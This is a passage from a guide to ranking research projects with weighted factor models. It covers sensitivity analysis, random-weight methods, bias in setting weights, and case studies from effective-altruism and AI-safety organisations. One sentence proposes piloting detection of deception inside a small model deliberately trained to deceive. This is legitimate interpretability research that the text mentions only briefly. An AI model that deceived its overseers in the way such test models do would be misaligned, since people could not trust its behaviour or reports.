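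Scoring is better than pairwise comparison when ideas arrive over several months, because a new project needs only its own row of scores. It is also better when a funder or colleague will want to see the reasons. The two methods also work well together. Each researcher can compare the six pairs before seeing any totals. In the example, counting wins gives the order A, C, B, D, as does the weighted sum. If the orders had differed, the group would have had reason to look for a missing criterion or a weight that nobody actually agrees with.

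Comparisons can only find the best project on the list, and all four could be poor. The researchers can guard against this by adding "spend another month looking for ideas" as a fifth option, which raises the number of pairs from six to ten.

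## Testing whether the ranking holds

The original table puts project A, the truthful-reasoning test set, ahead of project C, the replication, by 6.35 to 6.30. The three researchers could reasonably have chosen slightly different numbers for almost any entry, and two of the six weighting methods they tried put C first. Sensitivity analysis means changing the weights, scores or criteria to see whether the ranking changes. The Government Analysis Function recommends changing inputs one at a time first, to find which matter most, and then several together.

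### Changing one weight

The simplest test is to change one weight and rescale the others so that they keep their proportions. Suppose impact gets a weight of w instead of 0.40. The other three criteria then share 1 − w in the ratio 25:15:20. Averaged in that ratio, A's other scores come to (25 × 7 + 15 × 4 + 20 × 8) ÷ 60 = 6.583. The same average is 7.833 for C, 4.667 for D and 4.000 for B. The totals of the three leading projects are

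A = 6w + 6.583(1 − w)

C = 4w + 7.833(1 − w)

B = 9w + 4.000(1 − w)

If w is the weight on impact, A and C tie when 2w = 1.25(1 − w), which gives w = 1.25 ÷ 3.25 = 0.385. A and B tie when 3w = 2.583(1 − w), which gives w = 2.583 ÷ 5.583 = 0.463. So A leads only when w is between about 0.385 and 0.463. C leads below that range and B leads above it.

The same calculation works for the other weights.

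| Criterion | Current weight | A leads between | Leader just below | Leader just above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact | 0.40 | 0.385 and 0.463 | C | B |
| Tractability | 0.25 | 0.194 and 0.268 | B | C |
| Neglectedness | 0.15 | 0 and 0.164 | – | C |
| Team fit | 0.20 | 0.158 and 1 | C | – |

Three of the four weights are within 0.02 of a value at which the ranking changes. Nobody can say whether the weight on neglectedness should be 0.15 or 0.17, but that difference determines whether A or C ranks first. D, the theory paper, ranks first only if neglectedness gets more than half of the total weight.

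*Weight stability intervals for multi criteria decision analysis* calculates ranges like these exactly for weighted sums and applies them to ways of producing biogas. It identifies the most sensitive weights by how far each can move up and down. By this measure, impact is clearly more sensitive than team fit, because it has less room to move in either direction. Impact and tractability are harder to rank, because impact has less room to fall but more room to rise.

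A larger lead can also disappear. In a worked example in *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, option A leads option C by 85 to 78.5 on a 100-point scale. Raising one weight from 50% to 60% and lowering two others by five points each puts C ahead by 83 to 82.5. However, the example appears to contain an error, because C scores 40 on the first criterion in an earlier table and 80 in the reweighted one. With the original 40, A would still have led under the new weights, by 82.5 to 75. So it is worth checking the scores for copying errors before testing any weights.

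### Leaving out a criterion

Dropping a criterion is the same as setting its weight to zero. The table shows what happens when the group drops each criterion in turn and rescales the remaining weights.

| Criterion left out | A | C | B | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.35 | 6.30 | 6.00 | 5.60 |
| Impact | 6.58 | 7.83 | 4.00 | 4.67 |
| Tractability | 6.13 | 5.40 | 7.33 | 6.13 |
| Neglectedness | 6.76 | 6.18 | 6.00 | 5.18 |
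| Team fit | 5.94 | 6.13 | 6.25 | 6.25 |

Without team fit, A falls from first to last, while B and D tie for first. A's win therefore depends on its 8 for fit, the one criterion on which the researchers are grading themselves. If A deserves a 7, its total is 6.15 and C wins. Fit is still worth counting, because a project that suits these three people is a better choice for them. A colleague who has worked with all three could check A's fit score in ten minutes.

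The group should be suspicious if its ranking depends heavily on a criterion it added late or can't define well. If leaving out a criterion barely changes the ranking, the group can probably delete it and have less to score next time.

### Allowing for error in the scores

Both the scores and the weights can be wrong. Triantaphyllou and Sánchez's *A sensitivity analysis approach for some deterministic multi-criteria decision-making methods* (1997) describes a way to test a ranking against changes in both. In a weighted sum, a project ties with a higher-ranked one if its score on one criterion rises by the gap between their totals divided by that criterion's weight.

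| Project | Gap to A | Impact | Tractability | Neglectedness | Team fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C: replication | 0.05 | +0.13 | +0.20 | +0.33 | +0.25 |
| B: interpretability method | 0.35 | +0.88 | +1.40 | +2.33 | +1.75 |
| D: oversight theory | 0.75 | +1.88 | +3.00 | impossible | +3.75 |

One more point on any criterion is enough to change C's rank. By contrast, in an example about choosing a house in BPMSG's *Sensitivity Analysis in AHP*, one house's share of the financing score would have to rise from 27.9% to 48.3% before it changed places with another. Nobody is likely to misjudge financing by that much, so that part of the ranking is safe.

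The group can test the ranking with the ranges that the researchers wrote beside their scores. One researcher gave B a 2 for tractability and noted that it could be anything from 1 to 4. B's total is 5.75 with a 1 and 6.50 with a 4, which is enough for B to win. If the group does this for all 16 scores and sorts them by how far each one moves a total, it has the data for a tornado diagram, a bar chart with the most influential inputs at the top.

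All the scores are somewhat wrong at once. In the earlier calculation for three raters, the standard error of the gap between two projects was 0.65, which corresponds to 0.87 for each averaged score. That counted only each rater's random error. If mistakes shared by all three raters contribute an error of 0.5 to each score, the standard error of each score rises to 1 point (the square root of 0.87² + 0.5²), and that of the gap rises to about 0.75.

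A leads C by 0.05, which is 0.07 standard errors. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the chance that A is truly ahead is about 53% against C, 68% against B, and 84% against D. To be 90% sure that one project is better than another, the group would need a gap of nearly one point, and no two of these four projects are that far apart.

A is also less likely to beat all three rivals than to beat any one of them. With errors of this size, A has about a 41% chance of truly being the best of the four, compared with 37% for C, 17% for B and 5% for D.

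These figures assume that the errors are independent, and some won't be. If the group is too optimistic about the tractability of every project, those errors cancel out when it compares two projects. If one researcher favours B, that person's errors on B's four scores all raise its total, which is then less reliable than calculated.

A weighted sum limits the damage from any one bad score. Partly for that reason, Joey Savoie of Ambitious Impact (formerly Charity Entrepreneurship) would always choose a weighted factor model over a cost-effectiveness estimate if each were made in under five hours. He is much less sure at 50 hours, according to his comment under *Thinking About Decisions as a Weighted Factor Model*. But one bad score can still change the ranking when totals are close. A one-point error can move a total by up to 0.40, which is eight times A's lead.

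### Drawing the weights at random

The first test moved one weight at a time. A more thorough test tries thousands of complete sets of weights and counts how often each project comes first. This is the idea behind stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis (SMAA), which Lahdelma, Hokkanen and Salminen (1998) developed for groups whose members can't or won't state their weights. The analyst works out which weights would put each option first. The original method covered only first place, and Lahdelma and Salminen's *SMAA-2* (2001) extended it to every rank.

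Tervonen (2007), in *New directions in Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis*, gives a simple way to draw the weights. For four criteria, it works like this:

1. Draw three random numbers between 0 and 1 and sort them, for example 0.22, 0.61 and 0.70.
2. Put 0 at the start and 1 at the end, and take the gaps between neighbours as the weights. Here they are 0.22 for impact, 0.39 for tractability, 0.09 for neglectedness and 0.30 for team fit.
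3. Calculate every project's total and record the winner. With these weights C wins with 7.12, ahead of A with 6.81.
4. Repeat about 10,000 times and divide each project's wins by the number of draws.

This method makes every possible set of weights equally likely. The more obvious method, drawing four random numbers and dividing each by their sum, produces too many sets that are close to equal weights. According to Tervonen, 9,604 draws are enough to get each share within one percentage point with 95% confidence, however many criteria there are. A spreadsheet can handle that many draws, and Gert van Valkenhoef has written a free R package that does the whole analysis.

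If the group agrees on the order of the criteria but not on the exact weights, it can sort each set of weights into that order before using it. With only four criteria, one can also calculate the shares exactly, as volumes, and the table gives those values. The second column uses the order behind the original weights (impact, tractability, team fit, neglectedness), and the third swaps impact and tractability.

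| Project | First, any weights | First, impact weighted most | First, tractability weighted most |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: truthful-reasoning test set | 17.5% | 49.4% | 5.7% |
| C: replication | 56.6% | 12.0% | 94.3% |
| B: interpretability method | 18.0% | 38.6% | 0% |
| D: oversight theory | 7.9% | 0% | 0% |

If the researchers don't know anything about the weights, C looks best by a wide margin. Once they agree that impact counts most, C becomes the least likely of the three serious candidates to come first, and the choice is mainly between A and B. As the centroid weights suggested, the ranking depends most on whether impact or tractability counts more. D never comes first with either order, so they can drop it with some confidence.

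Another statistic is the share of draws in which one option beats another, which *Deck of Cards method for Hierarchical, Robust and Stochastic Ordinal Regression* (2024) calls the pairwise winning index. With impact weighted most, A beats C in 88% of draws and beats B in 61%. *Representation of preferences for multiple criteria decision aiding* (2024) uses this index, with 100,000 sets of weights, to check how firmly a dean can rank some students.

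The 57% in the first column is the share of all possible sets of weights under which C ranks first, not the probability that C is the best project. The group would never choose most of those sets. The random sets also average out to equal weights, under which C already leads. The choice of distribution is a judgment too, and *Inducing a probability distribution in Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis* (2023) treats it as information about people's preferences.

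Random weights don't prevent double counting either. Tervonen describes a study that compared ten sets of elevators for a high-rise office building on six criteria. Four of the criteria measured waiting and journey times and were so strongly correlated that they amounted to a single criterion, quality of service. With unrestricted weights, service would have counted for too much, so the analysts gave cost and floor space a minimum weight of 0.1 each. They then eliminated half of the options, identified four good ones, and recommended one of those as a compromise.

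SMAA also reports the average of all the weights that put a given project first, known as its central weights. For the order with impact on top, they are:

| Project | Impact | Tractability | Neglectedness | Team fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: truthful-reasoning test set | 0.46 | 0.32 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| B: interpretability method | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| C: replication | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.19 |

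This table may be the best one to discuss in a meeting. Someone who prefers B can see that a typical set of weights favoring it gives impact about two thirds of the total, and can say whether they think impact deserves that much.

Finally, SMAA can combine uncertain weights with uncertain scores. An option's confidence factor is the chance that it comes first under its own central weights, allowing for errors in the scores. With a standard error of 1 point per score, A's confidence factor is about 54%, so even someone with typical pro-A weights should think A only slightly more likely than not to come first. Tervonen advises against choosing an option with a low confidence factor and recommends collecting better data if the option still looks attractive.

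### What to do with the result

If the same project wins in every test, the group can choose it and stop. Here the tests rule out D, show A and C too close to separate, and leave B as an option for anyone who cares a lot about impact.

The researchers should treat A and C as tied and record them that way, because a list that ranks A above C will look like a finding a month later. Although the estimates are tied, the true totals differ by about 0.6 points on average under the errors assumed above. If the group could learn both true totals and choose the higher, its project would be 0.28 points better, on average, than A. That gain is equivalent to 0.7 points of impact, so some more research is justified.

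Any further research time should go into the scores that could change the decision. If all scores are equally uncertain, impact accounts for 56% of the error in the totals because it has the largest weight. The group also never wrote a rubric for impact, so it could start there. For A, the researchers could ask two or three people who evaluate models at AI companies whether they would use the test set. If the answers lower A's impact score from 6 to 5, its total drops to 5.95 and it falls to third place. If they raise the score to 7, A leads with 6.75. Another hour spent on A's neglectedness score would change its total much less.

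Reading and asking around won't help much with B, because nobody knows whether the hardest step can work, but a short pilot might. The group could spend a week on a small model deliberately trained to deceive, trying to confirm that a suspicious pattern inside it really is deception. B needs a tractability score of at least 3.4 to catch A, so a pilot that could only raise the score from 2 to 3 isn't worth running. The researchers should also decide in advance what result would be good enough, so that those who favor B don't treat any result as encouraging.

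If A and C are still tied after that, the group can choose between them using factors that aren't in the table, such as which project is easier to abandon after a month, or which one the person doing most of the work is more excited about. If nobody can think of a factor that favors either project, a coin toss is fine, since spending two more weeks in meetings would be much worse.

### When the group wants a different answer

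Fixing the weights before scoring, as advised earlier, matters a great deal when the thresholds are this close. B wins with an impact weight of 0.47, but C wins at 0.38. Both weights sound reasonable, so a researcher can choose the one that favours a preferred project without being dishonest.

People do something similar in hiring, according to Uhlmann and Cohen's *Constructed Criteria*. In three studies, participants assessed men and women for stereotypically male or female jobs. They decided that the job required whatever credentials the candidate of the preferred gender had, but they didn't see the men and women as having different strengths and weaknesses. The discrimination disappeared when participants committed to hiring criteria before learning the applicant's gender.

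These studies were about hiring, so they don't show how often research groups do the same. But they suggest that careful scoring isn't enough, since people can score every option fairly and still change the weights. A group can guard against this by committing to the weights before scoring and keeping a dated copy, so that any later change is visible.

The opposing view is that a ranking is useful evidence when it feels wrong. Bits and Bobs' *A pattern I use to make decisions in ambiguity* (2025) recommends building a table from one's own intuitions and looking at the resulting ranking. If it feels wrong, a criterion may be missing or a weight may be off, so the user corrects the table and repeats until the choice feels good. In a milder version from British guidance, a facilitator calculates the totals, checks whether the order is what the group expected given its scores, and explains how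 much each criterion contributed.

This view is partly right. As the Government Analysis Function explains, the method indicates what people should choose if they are consistent with the preferences they stated earlier, and it rarely captures everything that matters. People often know things that they forgot to put in the table. But if they repeat the exercise until the result feels good, someone who started with a favourite will always stop when it comes first. That may be harmless when one person is choosing a flat, but three people who disagree will end up with the favourite of whoever argues longest.

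The group can usually tell a real omission from a rationalisation by testing the proposed change. Suppose the researcher who likes B says that the table leaves out how much the group would learn if a project failed. The others can ask for a definition of the new criterion that doesn't mention B, agree on a weight of 0.15, shrink the other weights to make room, and only then score all four projects on it. If B gets 8, C 6, and A and D 5 each, the new totals are B 6.30, C 6.26, A 6.15 and D 5.51.

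Adding the criterion moved B into first place, but the criterion looks genuine. The reason for including it would hold even if B weren't on the list, and it also moved C ahead of A, which nobody had asked for. By contrast, the only reason for setting the weight on impact to 0.47 is the result it produces. B's new lead of 0.04 is as weak as A's old one, so the change has turned a two-way tie into a three-way tie.

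If all three researchers separately feel that the ranking is wrong, they have probably left something out. If only the person who proposed B feels that way, favouritism is more likely. One test is whether that person would accept the same change if it put their least favourite project first. One correction with a clear reason is normal, but a second or third that helps the same project suggests favouritism. The group can check for this by keeping the original table and logging every change with its reason.

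Sometimes the group will want to override the model's ranking without changing the model, for example because nobody wants to spend six months on a replication. That is a legitimate reason, and it is better to record it as an override than to adjust the weights to fit it. The record should include the original ranking, the reason for departing from it and what the group expects to happen, so that someone can check in six months whether the override was a good idea.

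## What organisations that used these models found

Four organisations have published accounts of using a weighted factor model. Rethink Priorities and Charity Entrepreneurship investigate ideas for new organisations, then look for people to found them. The founders of two AI safety nonprofits, Catalyze Impact and StakeOut.AI, each used a model for a decision of their own.

All four accounts are self-reports with no comparison group, such as a similar team choosing among the same ideas without a model, so they can't show whether scoring led to better choices. They also aren't independent, because the founders of Catalyze Impact and StakeOut.AI both learned the method from Charity Entrepreneurship's materials. They are more useful for practical questions, such as how long scoring takes and what people would do differently next time.

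### Three hundred ideas in a hundred hours

Rethink Priorities is a research organisation with close ties to effective altruism. In 2023 its Existential Security Team wanted to launch projects that reduce existential risk. The team had built its first model in 2022 to compare ideas for very large projects. The model had five criteria: reduction in existential risk, cost, tractability, downside risk and Rethink Priorities' own advantage in doing the work (Rethink Priorities, 2023). The team then grouped the ideas by their average rank and by how much the scorers' ranks varied, which kept disagreements visible.

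For the new round, Rethink Priorities' *Existential Security Incubation* lists potential impact, cost, downside risk, pilotability and neglectedness. Pilotability presumably means how easily someone could try the project on a small scale first. Rethink Priorities describes the process in five steps:

1. The team collected about 300 ideas, roughly 80% of them from people outside it.
2. Three researchers scored the ideas in the model, spending about two minutes on each.
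3. One or two trusted people from the relevant fields looked at the top ideas and picked out any that seemed especially promising or unpromising.
4. One researcher spent about 30 minutes on each of the top 30, using the same criteria, and another checked the reasoning.
5. One researcher drew up a public list of twenty ideas, leaving out sensitive ones, and proposed a top five.

The whole process took about 100 hours. If all three researchers scored every idea, the quick round took 30 of those hours and the second look at the top 30 ideas took another 15. The rest presumably went into collecting ideas, consulting experts and writing.

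The team defined impact as what a project would achieve with very successful execution, at about the 90th percentile. It expected most of the value to come from a few outstanding successes, and it had a separate criterion for harm. One of the researchers said the impact score was "basically just a guess". This definition also means scoring each project as if somebody excellent will run it. A project that would achieve a lot under an excellent leader but nothing under an ordinary one scores as well as a project that almost anybody could run, unless another criterion accounts for the difference.

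The top five ideas were improving security at AI companies, getting those companies to coordinate on safety, bringing people into AI policy, helping researchers move from AI capabilities to safety, and finding markets for technologies that protect against pandemics. The team's contacts mostly worked on AI, so about 40% of the original 300 ideas concerned AI and only 15% biology, an imbalance that no scoring method can correct.

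The researchers had limited trust in their own ranking. They estimated a 40% chance that they would drop any given idea after another 5 to 10 hours of work, which was about the rate in their previous round. On that estimate, they would drop about eight of the twenty published ideas. They also kept the scores private because they worried that readers would rely too heavily on a ranking from a respected organisation.

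One of the top five ideas, organising coordination, soon became dated. A reader pointed out that the AI companies' own governance teams were better placed to do this, and that a new industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, seemed to be attempting it. A team member replied that there was still room for other kinds of coordination, but that the idea had probably become less tractable and less neglected since publication.

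Ben Snodin, who led the team, later reported that it seriously considered 19 of the 300 ideas and looked for founders for four of them. By December 2023 it was about to launch one external project, which would prepare university students for careers in American AI policy. This project closely resembles the third idea in the top five. The team had also been running an AI advocacy project itself since June.

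The incubation work took some 4,500 hours between April and December, or about two and a half person-years of full-time labour. The 100 hours of prioritising were only about 2% of that, but they influenced how the team spent much of the rest.

### Why the team's leader changed his mind

Looking back, Snodin felt that the weighted factor model "wasn't the best choice" for the team's project research. He thought it would have been better to find out what the central people in AI safety believed and really understand their views. Another promising approach, he suggested, was to build deep knowledge of one area, such as American AI policy, before looking at specific ideas. When a reader asked why, he gave four reasons, with the warning that they were quick and intuitive:

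- As far as he could remember, the model's results weren't very different from the team's first intuitions.
- The researchers had a limited understanding of what each project involved when they scored it.
- Central people in AI safety know so much about the context that their knowledge outweighs the risk of bias and groupthink.
- Working out what to do about a problem, if anything, and who should do it takes a deep understanding of the project and its field.

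Only the first of these is about the method, since the other three concern what the scorers knew and would also apply if the same people had ranked 300 ideas by intuition. Snodin describes the team as generalist and relatively junior, with one to five years of experience in work on existential risk, so experienced specialists might have got better results from the same spreadsheet.

Even the first reason has two possible explanations. The team's intuitions may have been good, and the model merely confirmed them. Or the halo effect may have shaped the scores, which is likely when people spend only two minutes on an idea. The model added little in either case, but if the halo effect was responsible, the remedy is to learn more about each idea before scoring it.

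The method was still partly to blame, because a person learns very little about any of 300 ideas by spending two minutes on each. The team could have used the same 30 hours for 30 one-hour conversations with people who knew the field.

Relying on central people risks favouring the ideas already circulating among them, and a systematic search ought to have its biggest advantage in finding ideas they have overlooked. Snodin accepts that risk, and he is probably right for a team that doesn't know the field well, but a team of specialists has less reason to defer to central people.

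Some of his other observations suggest criteria that the model lacked. Many of the ideas needed only an existing team willing to take them on, not a new organisation. At least one area turned out to be more crowded than the team had thought, even after an investigation it considered fairly thorough. Good founders were also scarcer than expected, although the impact scores had assumed excellent ones. It would have been useful to score each idea on whether the team could find someone to run it, or even to make that a pass-or-fail condition.

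The team then stopped treating incubation as its default and looked at other ways to support important projects, such as running them itself. Snodin's main reasons were that funding was harder to get than expected, that AI projects were harder to incubate than others, and that the pool of founders was weaker than the team had hoped. The change doesn't show that the weighted factor model failed, since even a perfect ranking of the 300 ideas wouldn't have solved the funding problem.

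Rethink Priorities later commissioned Michael Dickens, whose criticism of the ITN factors came up earlier, to review the AI safety field and find neglected projects. He spent three months on it and did almost the opposite of scoring a longlist. He first used his own judgment to narrow the field to two areas, advocacy about existential risk from AI and making advanced AI go well for animals. Only then did he list projects, and he chose four:

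- talking to policymakers about existential risk from AI
- drafting legislation
- persuading AI companies to train models that give weight to animal welfare
- developing and evaluating plans to protect animals after AI has transformed society

For each project, he explains how it could work, names the organisations already doing it and gives arguments for and against. He left out technical safety research mainly because it has more funding and because funders with more expertise were already looking for gaps there.

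This approach gave Dickens time to talk to people who knew his two areas, roughly as Snodin had recommended. After about a week he found the idea about training AI models, mostly because he spoke to people who had done more research than he had. But the approach depends heavily on one person's early judgments. Dickens admits that he chose strong recommendations that only make sense to people who share certain beliefs over weak ones that are easy to accept. He also thinks his decision to leave out topics such as the welfare of digital minds deserved much more attention than he gave it. If he had used a model with three scorers, two other people would at least have seen that decision.

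### Charity Entrepreneurship's use of the model over time

Charity Entrepreneurship has used weighted factor models for longer than the other organisations, and has gradually given them a smaller part in its final decisions. In its first search, for a charity to fight global poverty, it started with 30 options, mostly programmes that the charity evaluator GiveWell had already marked as priorities. The founders gave the most weight to cost-effectiveness, flexibility and scalability. They considered both how important each criterion was and how much they expected the options to differ on it, which is an informal version of swing weighting.

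After brief research, the founders kept the eight options that scored 7 or more and dropped the other 22. Deeper research narrowed the eight to five finalists, and the founders chose text-message reminders for childhood vaccinations. They started a charity to send the reminders, which later merged into another called Suvita. Fortify Health took up one of the other finalists, adding iron and folic acid to food, and now does this on a large scale in India. The founders mainly regretted not talking to experts earlier, because experts could have ruled out some options more quickly. Snodin drew much the same lesson from a different field.

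A team looking for fundraising methods scored 25 of them, kept the top eight, and went further by running a small trial of each. It decided that three were worth pursuing full-time: online advertising, fundraising by supporters among their friends, and gifts in wills. The team didn't test the 17 methods it had rejected, so nobody knows how many good ones the scoring missed. But it decided that five of the top eight weren't worth pursuing full-time, which is a good reason to run a trial before committing to a top-scoring method.

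By its 2019–20 research round, Charity Entrepreneurship had stopped using the model as its main method. The model was now one of four methods and counted for a quarter to a half of the final decision. The others were cost-effectiveness estimates, expert views and "informed consideration", in which the lead researcher investigates an idea without a fixed procedure. Charity Entrepreneurship considers informed consideration the closest of the four to common sense.

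The charity listed six weaknesses of the model, in order of importance:

- Few people use it in this formal way, so there may be a good reason against it that nobody has noticed.
- Its fixed questions and weights can't adapt to an unusual idea.
- Researchers spend hours on questions that don't matter for a particular idea and may miss one that does.
- Designing it takes a lot of time before any research comes out.
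- It makes soft judgments look like data.
- It can be hard to trace which evidence lies behind a score.

The second and third are probably the most serious for AI safety research. A replication and a theory paper succeed or fail for very different reasons, and the only questions that apply to both tend to be vague.

Charity Entrepreneurship also saw it as an advantage that the model can reach surprising conclusions. This seems to contradict Snodin, but the two organisations used different inputs. A spreadsheet about global health can include disease rates, populations and trial results that the researchers didn't know before looking them up. Rethink Priorities' researchers mostly filled their spreadsheet with guesses about projects nobody had tried, so little in it could surprise them.

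Charity Entrepreneurship's *Idea Sort Report* describes how the charity applied all four methods to more than 1,000 ideas in 2020. Researchers spent twenty minutes on each idea, five per method, then averaged its percentiles on the four methods. They had considered z-scores, but a few enormous cost-effectiveness estimates made the z-scores of ideas rated 125,000 and 0.3 almost identical. In earlier rounds, about half of the organisation's top charities had come from ideas that looked very strong in the first hour of research. The other half had been more surprising, so a twenty-minute cut will probably lose some good ideas.

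The charity planned to check which of the four methods best predicted its eventual recommendations. This would have shown which quick method gives similar results to a long investigation, and so which ones to drop to save time, but not which method finds good charities. The recommendations partly depended on the same four methods, so some correlation was guaranteed.

In *Thinking About Decisions as a Weighted Factor Model*, Joey Savoie estimates how much it helps to consider more options and more angles. He describes a half-hour exercise in which people think of at least three approaches and three quite different solutions, then compare the best three on at least nine pros and cons. He gives 66% odds that this finds the option that looks best in hindsight, against 20% for a more typical decision. He likes the method and cites no data for these guesses.

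By 2023, the charity was using the model for narrower jobs. The table shows the stages in Charity Entrepreneurship's *Our Research Process 2023-2024*.

| Stage | Ideas left | Hours | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating ideas | 150–400 | 50 | Asking experts and organisations, and reading widely |
| Quick prioritisation | About 50 | 120 | Two researchers rate each idea separately, taking 2–12 minutes |
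| Sorting | About 15 | 130 | Per idea: 40 minutes on evidence, 15 on a weighted factor model and 30 on quantitative estimates |
| Interviews and doubts | About 10 | 150 | At least one expert interview per idea, then 90 minutes on each major doubt |
| Deep reports | 2–4 | 700–900 | Full reports on 5–10 ideas, including a weighted factor model of countries |

The time spent per idea rises from less than an hour in the quick round to about 2.6 hours in sorting, 10 in the interview stage and at least 70 for a deep report. The model in the sorting stage covers only the ways a new charity could fail, and each team member fills it in independently. Expert interviews now come before the deep reports, as the founders had wanted after their first search.

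Charity Entrepreneurship has also traded as Ambitious Impact since February 2024, according to its *Trustees’ Annual Report for the year ended 31 March 2025* (2025). In a training guide for researchers, Ambitious Impact explains that its staff summarise their deep reports in a spreadsheet that helps them make the final choice of charities. The columns include quality of evidence, expert views, likely funding and remaining uncertainties. The guide presents this as an example of a decision spreadsheet without weights or a total.

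The guide recommends such a sheet over a weighted factor model when the decision is important and the spreadsheet is the only tool, when there are about 15 options rather than 100, or when turning the inputs into one number would lose valuable information. It lists choosing countries where a new charity could work as one of the main uses of weighted models. The criteria for this choice are often published statistics, and there are too many countries to investigate each one. Even then, the researchers often cap extreme z-scores so that India and China don't come first every time. Animal Charity Evaluators' *How We Evaluate Charities* mentions a weighted factor model that roughly estimates a charity's expected impact, partly from the countries it works in.

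The three researchers and their four projects meet all three of the guide's conditions for leaving out the weights. This is striking advice from an organisation that did much to popularise weighted models. But Ambitious Impact's decision-makers have deep reports to read, while the three researchers have only an afternoon's notes, and scores help them find out quickly where they disagree. They could reasonably keep the scores for that purpose and ignore the total when it can't separate the leading projects, as with A and C.

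The process seems to have kept its basic outline. Charity Entrepreneurship's *Our Research* describes several rounds that narrow hundreds of ideas in each cause area to between three and five, though the steps vary by area. *Introducing our newest recommended ideas*, from Ambitious Impact (AIM), presents four ideas for the programme that began in September 2026: mobile contraception clinics, pain relief for seriously ill people, guided self-help for depression, and taxes on sugary drinks. It justifies them by the evidence behind them, a clear path to implementation and the scale they could reach, but gives no scores.

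### How Catalyze Impact's founder chose what to build

Alexandra Bos used a staged search to decide which organisation to start, which led to Catalyze Impact, a nonprofit that helps the AI safety field grow. She collected about 85 ideas from published lists, her own notes and brainstorming, without researching any of them, then scored them in a weighted factor model. For a list of that length, she recommends spending one to four minutes on each idea.

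Before cutting the list to ten, she showed the top 30 to four people who knew her and the fields involved, and asked which ratings they would change and whether any of the 30 belonged in the top ten. This check takes little effort, but people who can see the scores will tend to stay close to them. She also suggests having others score the ideas separately, which avoids that problem.

She spent four to six hours researching each of the ten ideas, mostly looking at the evidence for it and the most likely reasons it would fail. She also spent an hour or two discussing the options with a few experts. She then spent another 15 to 20 hours on each of the best three ideas before picking one. The last two rounds therefore took 85 to 120 hours, or two to three weeks of full-time work.

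In the more detailed model for the ten, she added some criteria but gave them no weight because she was too uncertain about them. The most important of these was impact, which she didn't think she could estimate accurately as a number. She made it the main subject of her written reports instead, and considered it alongside the model.

Leaving impact out of the model can be reasonable, even though impact is the reason for the exercise. A guess with a weight of 0.40 does more damage than a guess with no weight, and Bos had four to six hours of notes on each idea, which gave more information about impact than a score could. Rethink Priorities did the opposite and gave its guesses about impact a column in the model. Bos's approach depends on someone weighing the reports against the scores. If the group in the invented example left impact out and followed only the remaining columns, the replication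 would win easily, as the earlier test of leaving out each criterion showed.

Bos argues that people who consider a wide range of ideas will probably find that their first favourite doesn't rank first. Snodin remembered the model's results as close to his team's intuitions. Both can be right, because a person can have good intuitions about 85 ideas and still start with a favourite from the first three that came to mind. In that case, most of the benefit comes from making the longlist rather than scoring it.

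The one thing she would change is working alone. She thinks a small group would have helped her stay motivated and keep to her time limits. She found it easy to spend far too long on the research, since every answer raised new uncertainties, so she advises setting the number of hours in advance.

### StakeOut.AI's mission statement

The founders of StakeOut.AI, which set out to warn the public about the dangers of advanced AI, used a model to choose the wording of their mission statement. Luk (2023) explains in *Crafting Our Mission Statement* that he and his co-founder Peter Park thought they had agreed on a mission. When they had to describe it within the word limits of application forms, they found that they hadn't settled how to word it.

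They wrote many versions and scored them on criteria such as clarity, uniqueness, relevance to the audience and power to inspire, which Luk had collected from business websites and a popular book on leadership. They gave a large weight to explaining why the organisation exists, and split this criterion into three parts (why, how and what). Luk found the final choice simple because the spreadsheet highlighted the top-scoring version in colour.

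Clarity had been one of the criteria, but the first commenter wrote that after reading the statement they still didn't know what StakeOut.AI did in concrete terms. The founders knew what they meant, so the winning version probably seemed clear to them, and their scores couldn't show that it would confuse a stranger. They would have learned more from five minutes with an outside reader than from another round of weighting. The same applies to any criterion about other people's reactions, such as whether an AI company would use project A's test set.

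Luk replied that they had kept the wording broad on purpose, to leave room for other kinds of outreach later. That aim is sensible but conflicts with clarity, and in a weighted sum, a statement's high score for being inspiring can offset its low score for clarity.

StakeOut.AI closed in February 2024 because no funder would support it. There is no reason to blame the mission statement, but the founders used the model on a question they could have tested directly, and Luk's account doesn't include a similar comparison of the projects the organisation might run.

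### Narrowing a longlist in stages

In all the searches for projects, people looked at many ideas briefly and a few for much longer, because studying every idea in depth would have taken too long. Rethink Priorities started with 300 ideas and expected that spending 5 to 10 hours on each idea that passed earlier screening would rule out 40% of them. Spending that long on all 300 would have taken 1,500 to 3,000 hours. The hard part is deciding how many ideas to keep after the first look, when the scores are least reliable.

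A rough calculation illustrates the risk. Suppose a group has forty ideas whose true values are normally distributed, and its quick scores correlate with those values at 0.5, which is optimistic for two minutes' thought about an unfamiliar project.

| Ideas kept out of 40 | Chance of keeping the best one | If the scores were random |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | About 89% | 50% |
| 10 | About 68% | 25% |
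| 4 | About 41% | 10% |

Cutting forty ideas straight to four would lose the best one more often than not. Keeping ten for a second look takes some extra hours but gives the best idea about a two-in-three chance of surviving. Losing it matters less if the second and third best are nearly as good, so a generous first cut is most worthwhile when a few ideas are far better than the rest.

The last stage has a similar problem. If each finalist has a 40% chance of failing a closer look, a group that investigates only its favourite has a 40% chance of ending up with no project. Investigating two finalists lowers the chance to 16%, and investigating three lowers it to about 6%. These figures assume that finalists fail for unrelated reasons. Rethink Priorities' projects all faced the same shortage of funding and founders, and a shared obstacle like that can stop every finalist at once.

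For the three researchers, a search through forty ideas could look like this:

1. Each person scores all forty ideas alone, at three minutes each. This takes two hours per person.
2. They keep the top ten, plus any idea that one of them rated very highly and the others didn't. One person spends about two hours on each, including a call with someone who works in that area.
3. They keep four, and one person spends a day on each, looking for the likeliest reason it would fail and running a small trial where possible.
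4. They spend an afternoon scoring the four with the full rubrics.

With ten ideas in the second step, this adds up to about 65 hours, or 2% of the time three people have in six months. Bos spent longer, but she was choosing an organisation to run for years. She advises people to spend less time on a choice that commits them for only a few months.

A research group also has some advantages over the organisations in these cases, which were mostly choosing something for a founder to build. It already knows who will do the work, so it doesn't need to find a founder and can judge how well each project suits the people involved. Its members may know their field better than Rethink Priorities' generalists knew theirs. But a longlist of forty will include topics that none of the three has worked on, and on those topics they are in the same position as Snodin's team. The calls in the second step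 matter most for those ideas, and the first question is whether someone else is already doing the work.

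## Whether scoring leads to better choices

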